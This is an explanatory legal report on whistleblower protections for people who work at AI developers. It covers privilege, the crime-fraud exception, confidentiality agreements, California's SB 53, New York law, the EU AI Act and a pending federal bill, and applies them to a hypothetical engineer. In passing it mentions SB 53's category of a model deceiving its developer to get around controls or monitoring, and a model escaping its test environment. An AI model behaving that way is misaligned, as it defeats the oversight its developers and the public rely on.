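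California, where many AI developers have their headquarters, has stricter rules, which generally let a lawyer reveal a client's confidences only to prevent a crime likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. A California lawyer who learned that a developer had misled the Defense Department about a test might have to keep quiet, while an engineer who knew the same thing could report it. Separate Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules let lawyers who represent publicly traded companies before the agency disclose some violations to it.

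### The crime-fraud exception

Attorney-client privilege does not cover communications that a client uses to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. Many courts require the party seeking the documents to show probable cause, which is much less than proof that a crime took place. A judge may read the documents privately before deciding. The advice must have furthered the wrongdoing, so a client who confesses a completed crime to a lawyer keeps the privilege.

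Courts have disagreed about how this exception applies to four documents on Meta's research into young users. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 over alleged harm to teenagers on its platforms. The evidence Meta handed over included these four exchanges, in which its researchers relayed advice from its lawyers. Meta then demanded them back as privileged.

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams refused in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* to let Meta withhold exchanges about its lawyers' advice on research. Two of the exchanges relayed advice to remove findings that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those findings. Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The lawyers gave this advice when related lawsuits against Meta were already under way. Williams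 found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability in those lawsuits, but she did not decide whether it had. She relied on earlier rulings that extend the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege to cover other misconduct that undermines the adversary system. Not every court reads the exception so broadly.

Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. That point was decisive in California, where two courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and rejected the crime-fraud exception. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) describes both rulings. The federal court accepted sworn statements from the employees and found that the versions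 from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court held that advice on the direction of future research, how to characterize it and whether to publish it stays privileged unless someone destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The brief supports Meta and comes from business groups that want a narrow exception, but Field (2026) also reported the federal outcome in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*.

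Williams had already refused to reconsider. Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* that Williams thought Meta was using "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the exchanges. According to the business groups' brief, she now also called them direct evidence of consumer fraud. The groups object that this reasoning would remove the privilege whenever an opponent alleges fraud and the lawyers' messages are relevant. They also criticize her for refusing to consider the employees' statements.

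The District's highest court declined to intervene in July 2026. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the judge's conclusion. The decision therefore leaves her order in place without fully endorsing her reasoning.

Under the California rulings, if an AI developer's lawyers advised it to end a line of dangerous-capability research or soften a conclusion, their advice would stay privileged but the research itself would not. In May 2026 Peter Kang, a magistrate judge in the federal litigation, ordered Meta to produce the original version of a slide deck that its in-house lawyers had urged an employee to alter. He let Meta withhold the lawyers' messages about it, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims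 in social media MDL* (2026). A whistleblower who knows that an earlier version of a safety report exists can help investigators a lot just by saying so, because they can then ask for that version.

The exception can also fail if the advice came after the alleged crime. In the OpenAI copyright case, a magistrate judge reasoned that messages about deleting the datasets came too late to have furthered the alleged crime of downloading the books, and Stein upheld her refusal to apply the exception. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reached a similar result for a document that Meta created after the alleged crime was complete.

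### Safety reviews run by lawyers

A company that expects a lawsuit or investigation can have its lawyers run a safety review and hire the technical experts. The experts report to the lawyers, who use the findings to give legal advice. The company can then claim that the report is privileged or protected as work product. Whether the claim succeeds depends mainly on why the company wanted the review.

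In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), a whistleblower sought records of a defense contractor's internal investigation into alleged fraud on government contracts. The D.C. Circuit held that attorney-client privilege applied because obtaining legal advice was one of the investigation's significant purposes, even though regulations required contractors to have compliance programs.

A federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to produce a security firm's report on the bank's 2019 data breach, although the bank's outside lawyers had arranged for the report. The bank already had a contract with the firm for similar work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. By the same reasoning, a report on how an AI model escaped its test environment would be harder to withhold if the developer's engineers needed it to fix the environment.

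Lawyers who interview staff for such a review should give an *Upjohn* warning, which explains that they represent the company and that the company alone controls the privilege. An engineer who hears this warning can still report what they saw in the laboratory. But if lawyers choose the tests, limit who sees the results and receive the findings orally, an investigator may have few unprivileged records to request, unless the company also commissions an audit outside legal privilege.

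OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. A board committee then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI shared very little of this with outsiders, publishing only a summary of the findings in March 2024. The summary attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, and said the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security.

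In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow, an investigative reporter, said the firm had given its findings only in oral briefings. He contrasted this with its reviews of Enron and WorldCom, which ran to hundreds of published pages. Tech Brew also reported that the investigation produced no written report. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who later joined the board had received the briefing, but a person who Farrow said had direct knowledge called that a lie. Whatever the reason for the oral briefings, they left no report that a court could order OpenAI to produce, and outsiders could not check the finding about safety.

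Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure later revealed some details of Altman's firing. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge had ordered OpenAI to hand over documents related to the firing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had helped remove Altman, also had to produce a memo about another co-founder, Greg Brockman. The board had reviewed that memo before the firing, according to MLex (2025).

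At the 2026 trial, Sutskever confirmed that he had written to the board in 2023 about Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" (Fortune, 2026). Helen Toner, a former director, testified that the board often did not hear about major developments. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) gives the launch of ChatGPT as one example. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer asked an expert witness to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. This is the lawyer's contention, not a finding.

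The jury decided for OpenAI on a threshold question of timing and never reached the underlying allegations, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The trial therefore did not settle whether the summary was right about safety. It did show that a privileged review cannot conceal evidence that already existed. Sutskever's memo and Toner's memories predated WilmerHale's interviews, and the firm's review could not make them privileged.

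### Confidentiality agreements

AI companies have used both non-disclosure agreements, in which the signer promises not to reveal confidential information, and non-disparagement agreements, in which the signer promises not to criticize the company. A non-disparagement agreement can cover true statements and information that is already public.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. The company later backed down, saying it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and released most former employees from such agreements. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

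The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Senator Chuck Grassley's office says he wrote to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman about the alleged use of illegally restrictive agreements.

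SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to communicate directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR $130,000 over a form warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC did not find that the form had stopped anyone from reporting. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over separation agreements that required employees to give up whistleblower awards, so the rule can apply to an AI developer even if its stock is not publicly traded.

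The rule would help an engineer who wanted to tell the SEC that a developer had misled investors about a safety test. It does not cover reports to Congress, an inspector general or a journalist. It also has an exception for agreements that protect information obtained through legal representation, so it gives the engineer no general right to hand over a lawyer's memo.

Defense contractors face other limits on what they can make employees sign. Section 4701 gives employees rights that no agreement can waive. A standard clause in federal contracts also forbids contractors from requiring confidentiality agreements that stop staff from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to government investigators.

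Trade-secret law has its own exception, in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Congress added it in 2016. It gives a person immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law if the disclosure meets all of these conditions:

- The recipient is a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney.
- The person makes the disclosure in confidence.
- Its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

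The immunity also covers trade secrets in a court filing made under seal, which keeps them out of the public record. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that explains it. An employer that does neither cannot recover extra damages or lawyers' fees from the employee under the federal act.

An employee may have to prove in court that they met the conditions for immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken boxes of documents and given them to his lawyer. The employee claimed immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the case because the record did not yet show what the documents contained or how he planned to use them.

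These rules leave considerable gaps. Neither protects an employee who goes to the press. An engineer who fears that a lawful release could help somebody build a biological weapon has no suspected violation to report under section 1833(b), and usually no securities violation to report to the SEC. Section 1833(b) also refers only to trade-secret law, so the employer may still sue for breach of contract. Courts often refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who reported wrongdoing to the government, but they decide case by case. Section 1833(b) does not excuse breaking into a computer system or authorize the disclosure of classified information.

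### The test results and the lawyer's memo

The table shows how these distinctions apply to the hypothetical engineer's report to the Defense Department's inspector general, assuming the test results are not classified.

| Material in the hypothetical case | What the engineer can describe | Whether to copy it | What to ask their own lawyer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw test results | Which tests the developer ran, what they showed and where it keeps the files | At most the missing results, from files the engineer may already open | Whether section 1833(b) covers the disclosure, and whether a copy is necessary at all |
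| The company lawyer's memo | That it exists, its date and its author, but not the advice | No | Whether the crime-fraud exception might apply, and how to mention the memo |

Suppose the memo lists the missing scores. If the engineer ran the tests, they can report the scores from their own knowledge, without using the memo. If they learned the scores only by reading the memo, which is a privileged communication, they should get legal advice before repeating them.

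The memo's purpose would determine whether the crime-fraud exception could apply. If the developer asked its lawyer whether the contract required the results and the lawyer said no, the memo is privileged even if the lawyer was wrong. If management wanted help wording a report that it knew would mislead the department, an investigator would have a good argument for the exception. A judge, rather than the engineer, would decide whether the exception applies.

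The engineer should tell their own lawyer about the memo before showing it, because a court can disqualify a lawyer who has read the other side's privileged documents. The raw results are easier to discuss because section 1833(b) expressly allows a person to disclose trade secrets to an attorney in confidence for the purpose of reporting a suspected violation.

The most common mistake is to take more documents than the report needs. An engineer who downloads the whole testing archive gives the company grounds for a lawsuit and a reason for dismissal that it can present as unrelated to the report. Using those documents later in a retaliation suit raises further problems. It is also risky to send files to a personal email account, even if the engineer was allowed to open them at work, or to keep copies at home while signing an exit agreement that certifies the return of all company documents.

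Employees also confuse the company's lawyer with their own. A company lawyer may be sympathetic, but the company can use whatever an employee tells that lawyer. Another mistake is to treat a "privileged" label as conclusive and stay silent about a test because someone put the label on a slide about it.

The engineer can often avoid copying anything by giving the inspector general the name of each test, the date it ran and the system that stores the results. The inspector general can then subpoena exactly those files.

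## Choosing a legally protected place to report

The hypothetical engineer could report the missing test results to the Defense Department's inspector general. A state attorney general, a member of Congress, the SEC or a European regulator might also act on the report. The choice of recipient affects which statutes apply, and the statutes differ in whom they protect and how serious the danger must be.

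The table compares the main routes as they stood at the start of December 2026. Its last column covers obstacles to delivering the report. Even after delivery, the White House or the company may withhold records from the recipient.

| Route | Who it protects | What they may report | Who may receive it | Remedy for retaliation | Can the White House or the company stop the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
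| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees for violations only | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | State attorney general, a federal authority, some managers and colleagues | Court order and lawyers' fees; damages disputed | No |
| New York's Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees, independent contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies, including the attorney general and Congress | Reinstatement, back pay, lawyers' fees, sometimes punitive damages | No, but the worker must usually try to tell the employer first |
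| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Employees, applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders | A breach of the AI Act | The company's channel, national authorities, the EU AI Office; the public as a last resort | Set by national law | No |
| Federal contractor law | Employees of contractors, subcontractors and grantees, except for most intelligence work | Gross mismanagement, violations related to the contract, substantial and specific danger | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement and others | Reinstatement, back pay, other compensation | No, but many recipients belong to the executive branch |
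| Securities law | Employees who report to the SEC; at publicly traded companies, also those who report elsewhere | A possible securities violation, such as deceiving investors | The SEC; for publicly traded companies, also Congress, other federal agencies and supervisors | Reinstatement and back pay, doubled for some SEC whistleblowers | No, but the president appoints the SEC's commissioners |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, failures to respond to danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | No, but retaliation complaints start at the Labor Department |

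Even if nobody obstructs a report to a federal official, it can end up with someone close to the White House. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent AI security incidents. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was also to be a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force. An employee who suspected the White House of protecting a developer might therefore prefer to approach a state official or Congress, although Ferguson's second role doesn't show that the White House influenced the investigation.

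The incoming Democratic majorities will be able to follow up on reports with subpoenas once the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. A member who can only write letters before then may chair a committee afterward. Section 4701 protects a contractor's employee who tells that member about a danger, whether before or after the new Congress convenes.

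### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Mondaq, it applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any California employee is protected when reporting a violation of the act, but only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

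A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* lists four kinds of incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
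- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior

An engineer who tests whether a model can help build biological weapons almost certainly qualifies for whistleblower protection. It is less clear whether a manager who schedules releases or a technician who maintains the company's network qualifies, and LawAI calls the definition ambiguous. The definition covers only employees, so it excludes freelancers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

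The danger must also be very large. The definition in Counsel Stack (2025) requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A warning about an attack likely to kill ten people and cause $200 million in damage would fall below this threshold. The harm must also come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the risk exists but does not have to prove it.

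SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced by FindLaw, also excludes risks from publicly accessible information and from lawful activity of the federal government. An employee of a defense contractor whose only concern is how the Defense Department lawfully plans to use a model is therefore not describing a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The exclusion for government activity does not cover the risk that the same model could help an outside attacker.

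A covered employee can report to the California attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them at work, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A federal inspector general counts as a federal authority, but a member of Congress may not, because the term could mean only agencies. Journalists are not on the list. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel.

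Reporting to California may not keep the information from the federal government. The state's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services may pass a covered employee's report to the federal government, the governor or the legislature, according to the text in Counsel Stack. They must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. An employee worried about the report being passed on should say so in it.

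Commentators disagree about what an employee can win under SB 53 after retaliation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says covered employees can seek damages, a court order and lawyers' fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the law does not provide compensatory or punitive damages and predicts litigation over what relief is available. The official summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53* mentions lawyers' fees but not damages. The act's remedies are in addition to those under other California laws, so an employee may be able to claim damages under one of those laws.

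### New York's portal and the RAISE Act

In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a confidential online portal. Mondaq describes several laws she could use against a company. The state's SHIELD Act requires reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims over unauthorized access to computers. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents, and the attorney general will be able to sue those that do not.

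The portal only receives complaints. Protection from retaliation comes mainly from section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which applies to every industry. It covers employees, former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, state laws mostly protect only reports of violations, and New York is the exception.

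Section 740 usually requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. The worker can skip this step in some circumstances, such as when they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence or reasonably believe a supervisor already knows and will not fix the problem. An engineer who plans to skip it should record the reason at the time.

In December 2026, New York law may protect a worker who reports a danger that the state attorney general can do little about. For example, if a worker reports that a model gives dangerous help with explosives, and no personal data or computer break-in is involved, Section 740 can protect the worker, but neither the SHIELD Act nor the computer fraud law addresses the danger. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general will be able to enforce the RAISE Act if the developer has failed to disclose its safety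 measures or report an incident.

Congress could weaken both states' AI laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that a House draft, the Great American AI Act, would override some state rules on how companies build models. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, said it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reported that by November Trahan was revising the safety part, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Section 740 looks less likely to be overridden than SB 53 or the RAISE Act because it does not regulate AI models.

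### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive prohibits retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. According to the German magazine Digital Magazin, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended that protection to reports of AI Act breaches since August 2, 2026. The directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders. An independent researcher with no working relationship to the company can report a breach but does not automatically get these protections.

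A worker can report inside the company or go directly to a national authority. Workers can also report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It opened a confidential reporting tool in late November 2025, about eight months before the directive covered breaches of the AI Act. Digital Magazin found no reliable figures on how many reports the tool had received or how quickly the office responded.

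The directive can protect someone who goes public, but usually only if they first reported to an authority and saw no appropriate action, or if they have reason to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. It does not protect anyone who hacks into a system to collect evidence.

Under the directive, a report must concern a breach, which can be conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules as well as conduct that plainly violates them. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks with large effects across the EU. A developer that ignores a dangerous test result may therefore be breaking EU law even if it breaks no US law.

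Reporting to the AI Office is less useful for defense work because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The Whistleblower Directive also leaves rules on classified information and legal privilege in place, so it would not authorize the engineer in the hypothetical case to send the AI Office the classified assessment or the lawyer's memo.

### Federal contractor law

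Section 4701 covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA, and section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code covers contractors of civilian agencies. An employee of a developer that sells a model to the Department of Energy would rely on section 4712. Both sections protect reports to almost the same recipients, and both cover employees of subcontractors and grantees.

These sections protect many people whom SB 53 does not. The employee doesn't need to have safety duties, and the danger can be well short of a catastrophe. The employee can report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. But the employer must have a federal contract, subcontract or grant.

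Section 4712 has the same intelligence exclusion as section 4701. An engineer at a developer with contracts for both the Army and the National Security Agency could therefore be protected when reporting on the Army work but not on the agency's work. Other statutes protect some intelligence contractors, but they list fewer recipients for protected reports.

An employee who suffers retaliation first complains to the agency's inspector general, who investigates and reports to the head of the agency, who may be a cabinet secretary. The agency head can order the contractor to reinstate and compensate the employee. If the agency head refuses or takes too long, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

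The sections also prohibit a contractor from retaliating at an official's request, unless the official gave an order that left the contractor no choice and had the authority to give it. The Congressional Record shows the Senate taking up S. 874, a bill intended to protect whistleblowers, including contractors, when a federal employee orders a reprisal. Without such a change, an agency official with authority over a contractor's staffing could order it to remove an engineer from a project, and the contractor could cite the order in its defense.

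### Deceiving investors or the government

Two securities statutes protect employees who report that a developer has misled investors about safety. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of publicly traded companies, and of those companies' contractors, who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers employees of private companies, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee of a private developer who tells a manager first and loses their job before contacting the SEC may have neither protection.

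The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects when their original information leads to penalties over $1 million. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes settled SEC charges against two investment advisers accused of exaggerating their use of AI. Those cases concerned claims about having AI at all, so they are only a rough precedent for claims about safety. A stronger complaint would be that a developer told investors its model had passed a security test when managers knew it had failed. A developer that says nothing about a dangerous result may not have misled anyone in a way that securities law covers.

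If the developer deceived the government, an employee can consider the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and keep part of any money recovered. A developer might have made such a claim if it billed the Defense Department while hiding that it had failed a test the contract required. The lawsuit stays secret at first so that the Justice Department can investigate and decide whether to take over. The department can also ask the court to dismiss the case against the whistleblower's wishes, so the executive branch has more control over this route than over a letter to Congress.

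### When the danger is legal

No US federal statute sets a general safety standard that an AI model must meet before release. Suppose an engineer at a developer with no government contracts finds that a model can help an amateur attack a water utility. Managers read the result and release the model on schedule, without lying to anyone or breaking any rule.

In New York the engineer could rely on section 740. In California the engineer would need to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe the attack could pass SB 53's threshold. Workers in most other states would have no clear protection. In the EU the release might breach the duty to reduce systemic risks.

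SB 53 narrows this gap indirectly. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a framework includes a review before release, skipping that review violates the act. Any California employee can then report the violation, whether or not they have safety duties, without estimating how many people might die. Employees have less to report if the developer's framework is vague.

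Lawmakers have a reason not to protect every warning: engineers often disagree about how dangerous a model is, and protecting every such disagreement could make ordinary management decisions hard to defend. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" is meant to exclude vague fears. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A measured test result gives an AI engineer concrete evidence on all three points. An engineer worried about what a future model might do would have a weaker claim.

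### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill numbered S. 1792, would give nationwide protection to some reports of legal but dangerous conduct. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five senators from both parties introduced it on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. According to MeriTalk, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, lead the House version, H.R. 3460.

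The U.S. Senate text covers two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. An "AI violation" is an AI-related violation of federal law or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

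Under the bill's definition, reporting a danger is protected only if the company failed to respond to it, or the person reporting reasonably believes it failed to. Supporters often describe the bill more broadly, as protecting anyone who reports a danger. If an engineer reported a dangerous result to Congress an hour after finding it, the company could argue that it had not yet had time to respond. The engineer would be in a stronger position after telling a manager, whom the bill also lists as a recipient, and seeing no adequate response.

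Under the bill, the worker could report outside the company to an appropriate regulatory official, the attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill does not name journalists or inspectors general, though an inspector general's office with criminal investigators could argue that it is a law enforcement agency. The bill protects only a "lawful act", so it would not cover someone who illegally disclosed a classified document.

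A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A successful worker would get their job back, along with compensation, lawyers' fees and twice their lost pay. No contract, including an employment or severance agreement, could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first.

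Under the bill, a worker must complain to the Labor Department before suing, and may have only 90 days to file that complaint. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation whistleblower law, which sets the 90-day limit. The six-year period that The Legal 500 highlights for filing a claim applies to the later lawsuit. Unless Congress clarifies the text, a worker who waits a year might be too late.

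### Supporters, critics and the failed vote

The sponsors of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act argue that secrecy agreements discourage AI workers from approaching the government (Senator Coons's office, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to Senator Grassley's office (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Sayidali and colleagues argue that Congress passed earlier whistleblower laws only after scandals such as Enron, and should not wait for an AI catastrophe. They also say that federal law has used the "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

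Supporters of a federal statute can also point to recent events at OpenAI. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI fired three employees, one of whom believed they were fired for prioritizing safety. That belief does not establish why the company fired them, but a federal statute would give such a dispute a clearer path to court.

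Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far but say it leaves significant gaps that Congress could close by borrowing from other whistleblower laws. The Legal 500 notes that the bill offers no financial reward, unlike the SEC's program. A reward could matter to an employee with millions of dollars in company stock, although it might also encourage weak complaints. The bill also does not require anyone who receives a report to investigate it, so an employee could be fully protected and still have the report go unread.

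In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate skip a recorded vote. A single objection stops a bill under that procedure (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*, 2026). The attempt failed. The Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on November 5 but didn't say who had objected. In the same week as Grassley's attempt, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a different AI safety bill by Senator Mark Warner, according to Warner's office (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). That doesn't show that Cruz also opposed Grassley's bill.

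In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed adding nearly the same protections to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues praise their amendment for extending protection to contractors, although the original bill also covers independent contractors. On December 1, Lau and colleagues reported that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defense bill, with much of the attention on chip exports. If neither measure passes before the new Congress convenes on January 3, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill.

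### The hypothetical engineer's choice

If the hypothetical engineer is an employee in California who runs dangerous-capability tests, and the developer's contract is not with an intelligence agency, the best first recipient is the Defense Department's inspector general. Section 4701 lists inspectors general as recipients and has no 50-person threshold. If the missing results also suggest a catastrophic risk, the same report may qualify under SB 53, because the inspector general is a federal authority. The engineer could then claim protection under both laws.

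If the engineer distrusts federal officials, the California attorney general is a reasonable alternative. The state can act on a violation of SB 53, but it has no authority to determine whether the Defense Department received everything its contract required. A member of Congress could ask the department about that, and section 4701 protects the engineer for reporting to a member. The engineer should leave the classified assessment out of either report.

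The answer changes if the engineer is a contractor. Section 4701 still protects an engineer employed by an outside testing firm if the firm is a subcontractor on the defense contract. A self-employed engineer whom the developer pays directly has a harder case, because SB 53 covers only employees and section 4701 does not clearly cover a subcontractor who works alone. If the work is in New York, section 740 covers independent contractors. The False Claims Act also protects contractors from retaliation, but only for trying to stop false claims for payment. The pending federal bill would help the self-employed engineer most.

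An engineer who works for the developer's office in Paris or Dublin should first consider reporting to the AI Office and the national authority, because US retaliation laws often do not apply to jobs abroad. The engineer would also need to allege a different violation, since leaving results out of a report to the US Defense Department does not in itself breach the AI Act. If the developer sells the same model in Europe and left the same results out of its risk assessment there, that omission could be a breach.

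Sending the raw results to Brussels also carries legal risks in the United States. The trade-secret immunity in section 1833(b) covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials in the United States, not to a European regulator. European law protects necessary disclosures, but an American court might not apply it. Technical details of a weapons-related test could also fall under US export controls. The engineer can reduce both risks by telling the AI Office which tests exist and letting it request the results from the developer.

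If the engineer had no safety duties and found the results while maintaining the company's servers, the best route would still be section 4701, which does not depend on the employee's role. SB 53 would protect this engineer for reporting a violation of the act, but probably not for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. If the developer also had no federal contract, an engineer in California who wanted to warn about a danger that broke no law might have no clear statutory protection, while one doing the same job in New York would.

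## What an inspector general can obtain, and where the review stops

The Inspector General Act of 1978, now sections 401 to 424 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, gives the Defense Department's inspector general (IG) access to nearly all of the department's records and the power to subpoena its contractors. An engineer who reports missing test results to the IG's office therefore doesn't have to copy documents to prove the case. The office has had much less success learning what the White House said to the department, and the president can dismiss the IG.

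### Intake and deadlines

Most complaints reach the IG's office through the Defense Hotline. Staff first check whether a complaint concerns the department's programs or operations. They may then open an audit, pass a suspected crime to the office's Defense Criminal Investigative Service, or refer the complaint to another part of the department. A referred complaint can reach the officials who manage the contract. A complainant who fears this should say so at the start.

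Under the act, an IG may not identify agency employees who complain, or anyone who reports through the IG's website, without their consent unless disclosure becomes unavoidable during the investigation. On a small team, the IG's questions may still point to the source, for example if they concern a test that only three people ran.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in September 2025 that he would end anonymous complaints in the department's IG system. Newhouse (2025) reports in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* that good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties expected that moves by Hegseth and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, would discourage whistleblowers. The act, which a secretary cannot repeal, still lets people report through the website without giving a name.

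No statute sets a date by which the IG must investigate a safety concern, or requires the IG to investigate it at all. The contractor statutes, sections 4701 and 4712, set deadlines only for complaints of retaliation:

- The employee has three years after the retaliation to complain to the IG.
- The IG has 180 days to investigate and report, and up to 180 more if the employee agrees.
- The agency head has 30 days after receiving the report to order a remedy or refuse one.
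- The employee can sue if the agency head refuses, or if 210 days pass without an order. An extension of the investigation lengthens this period.

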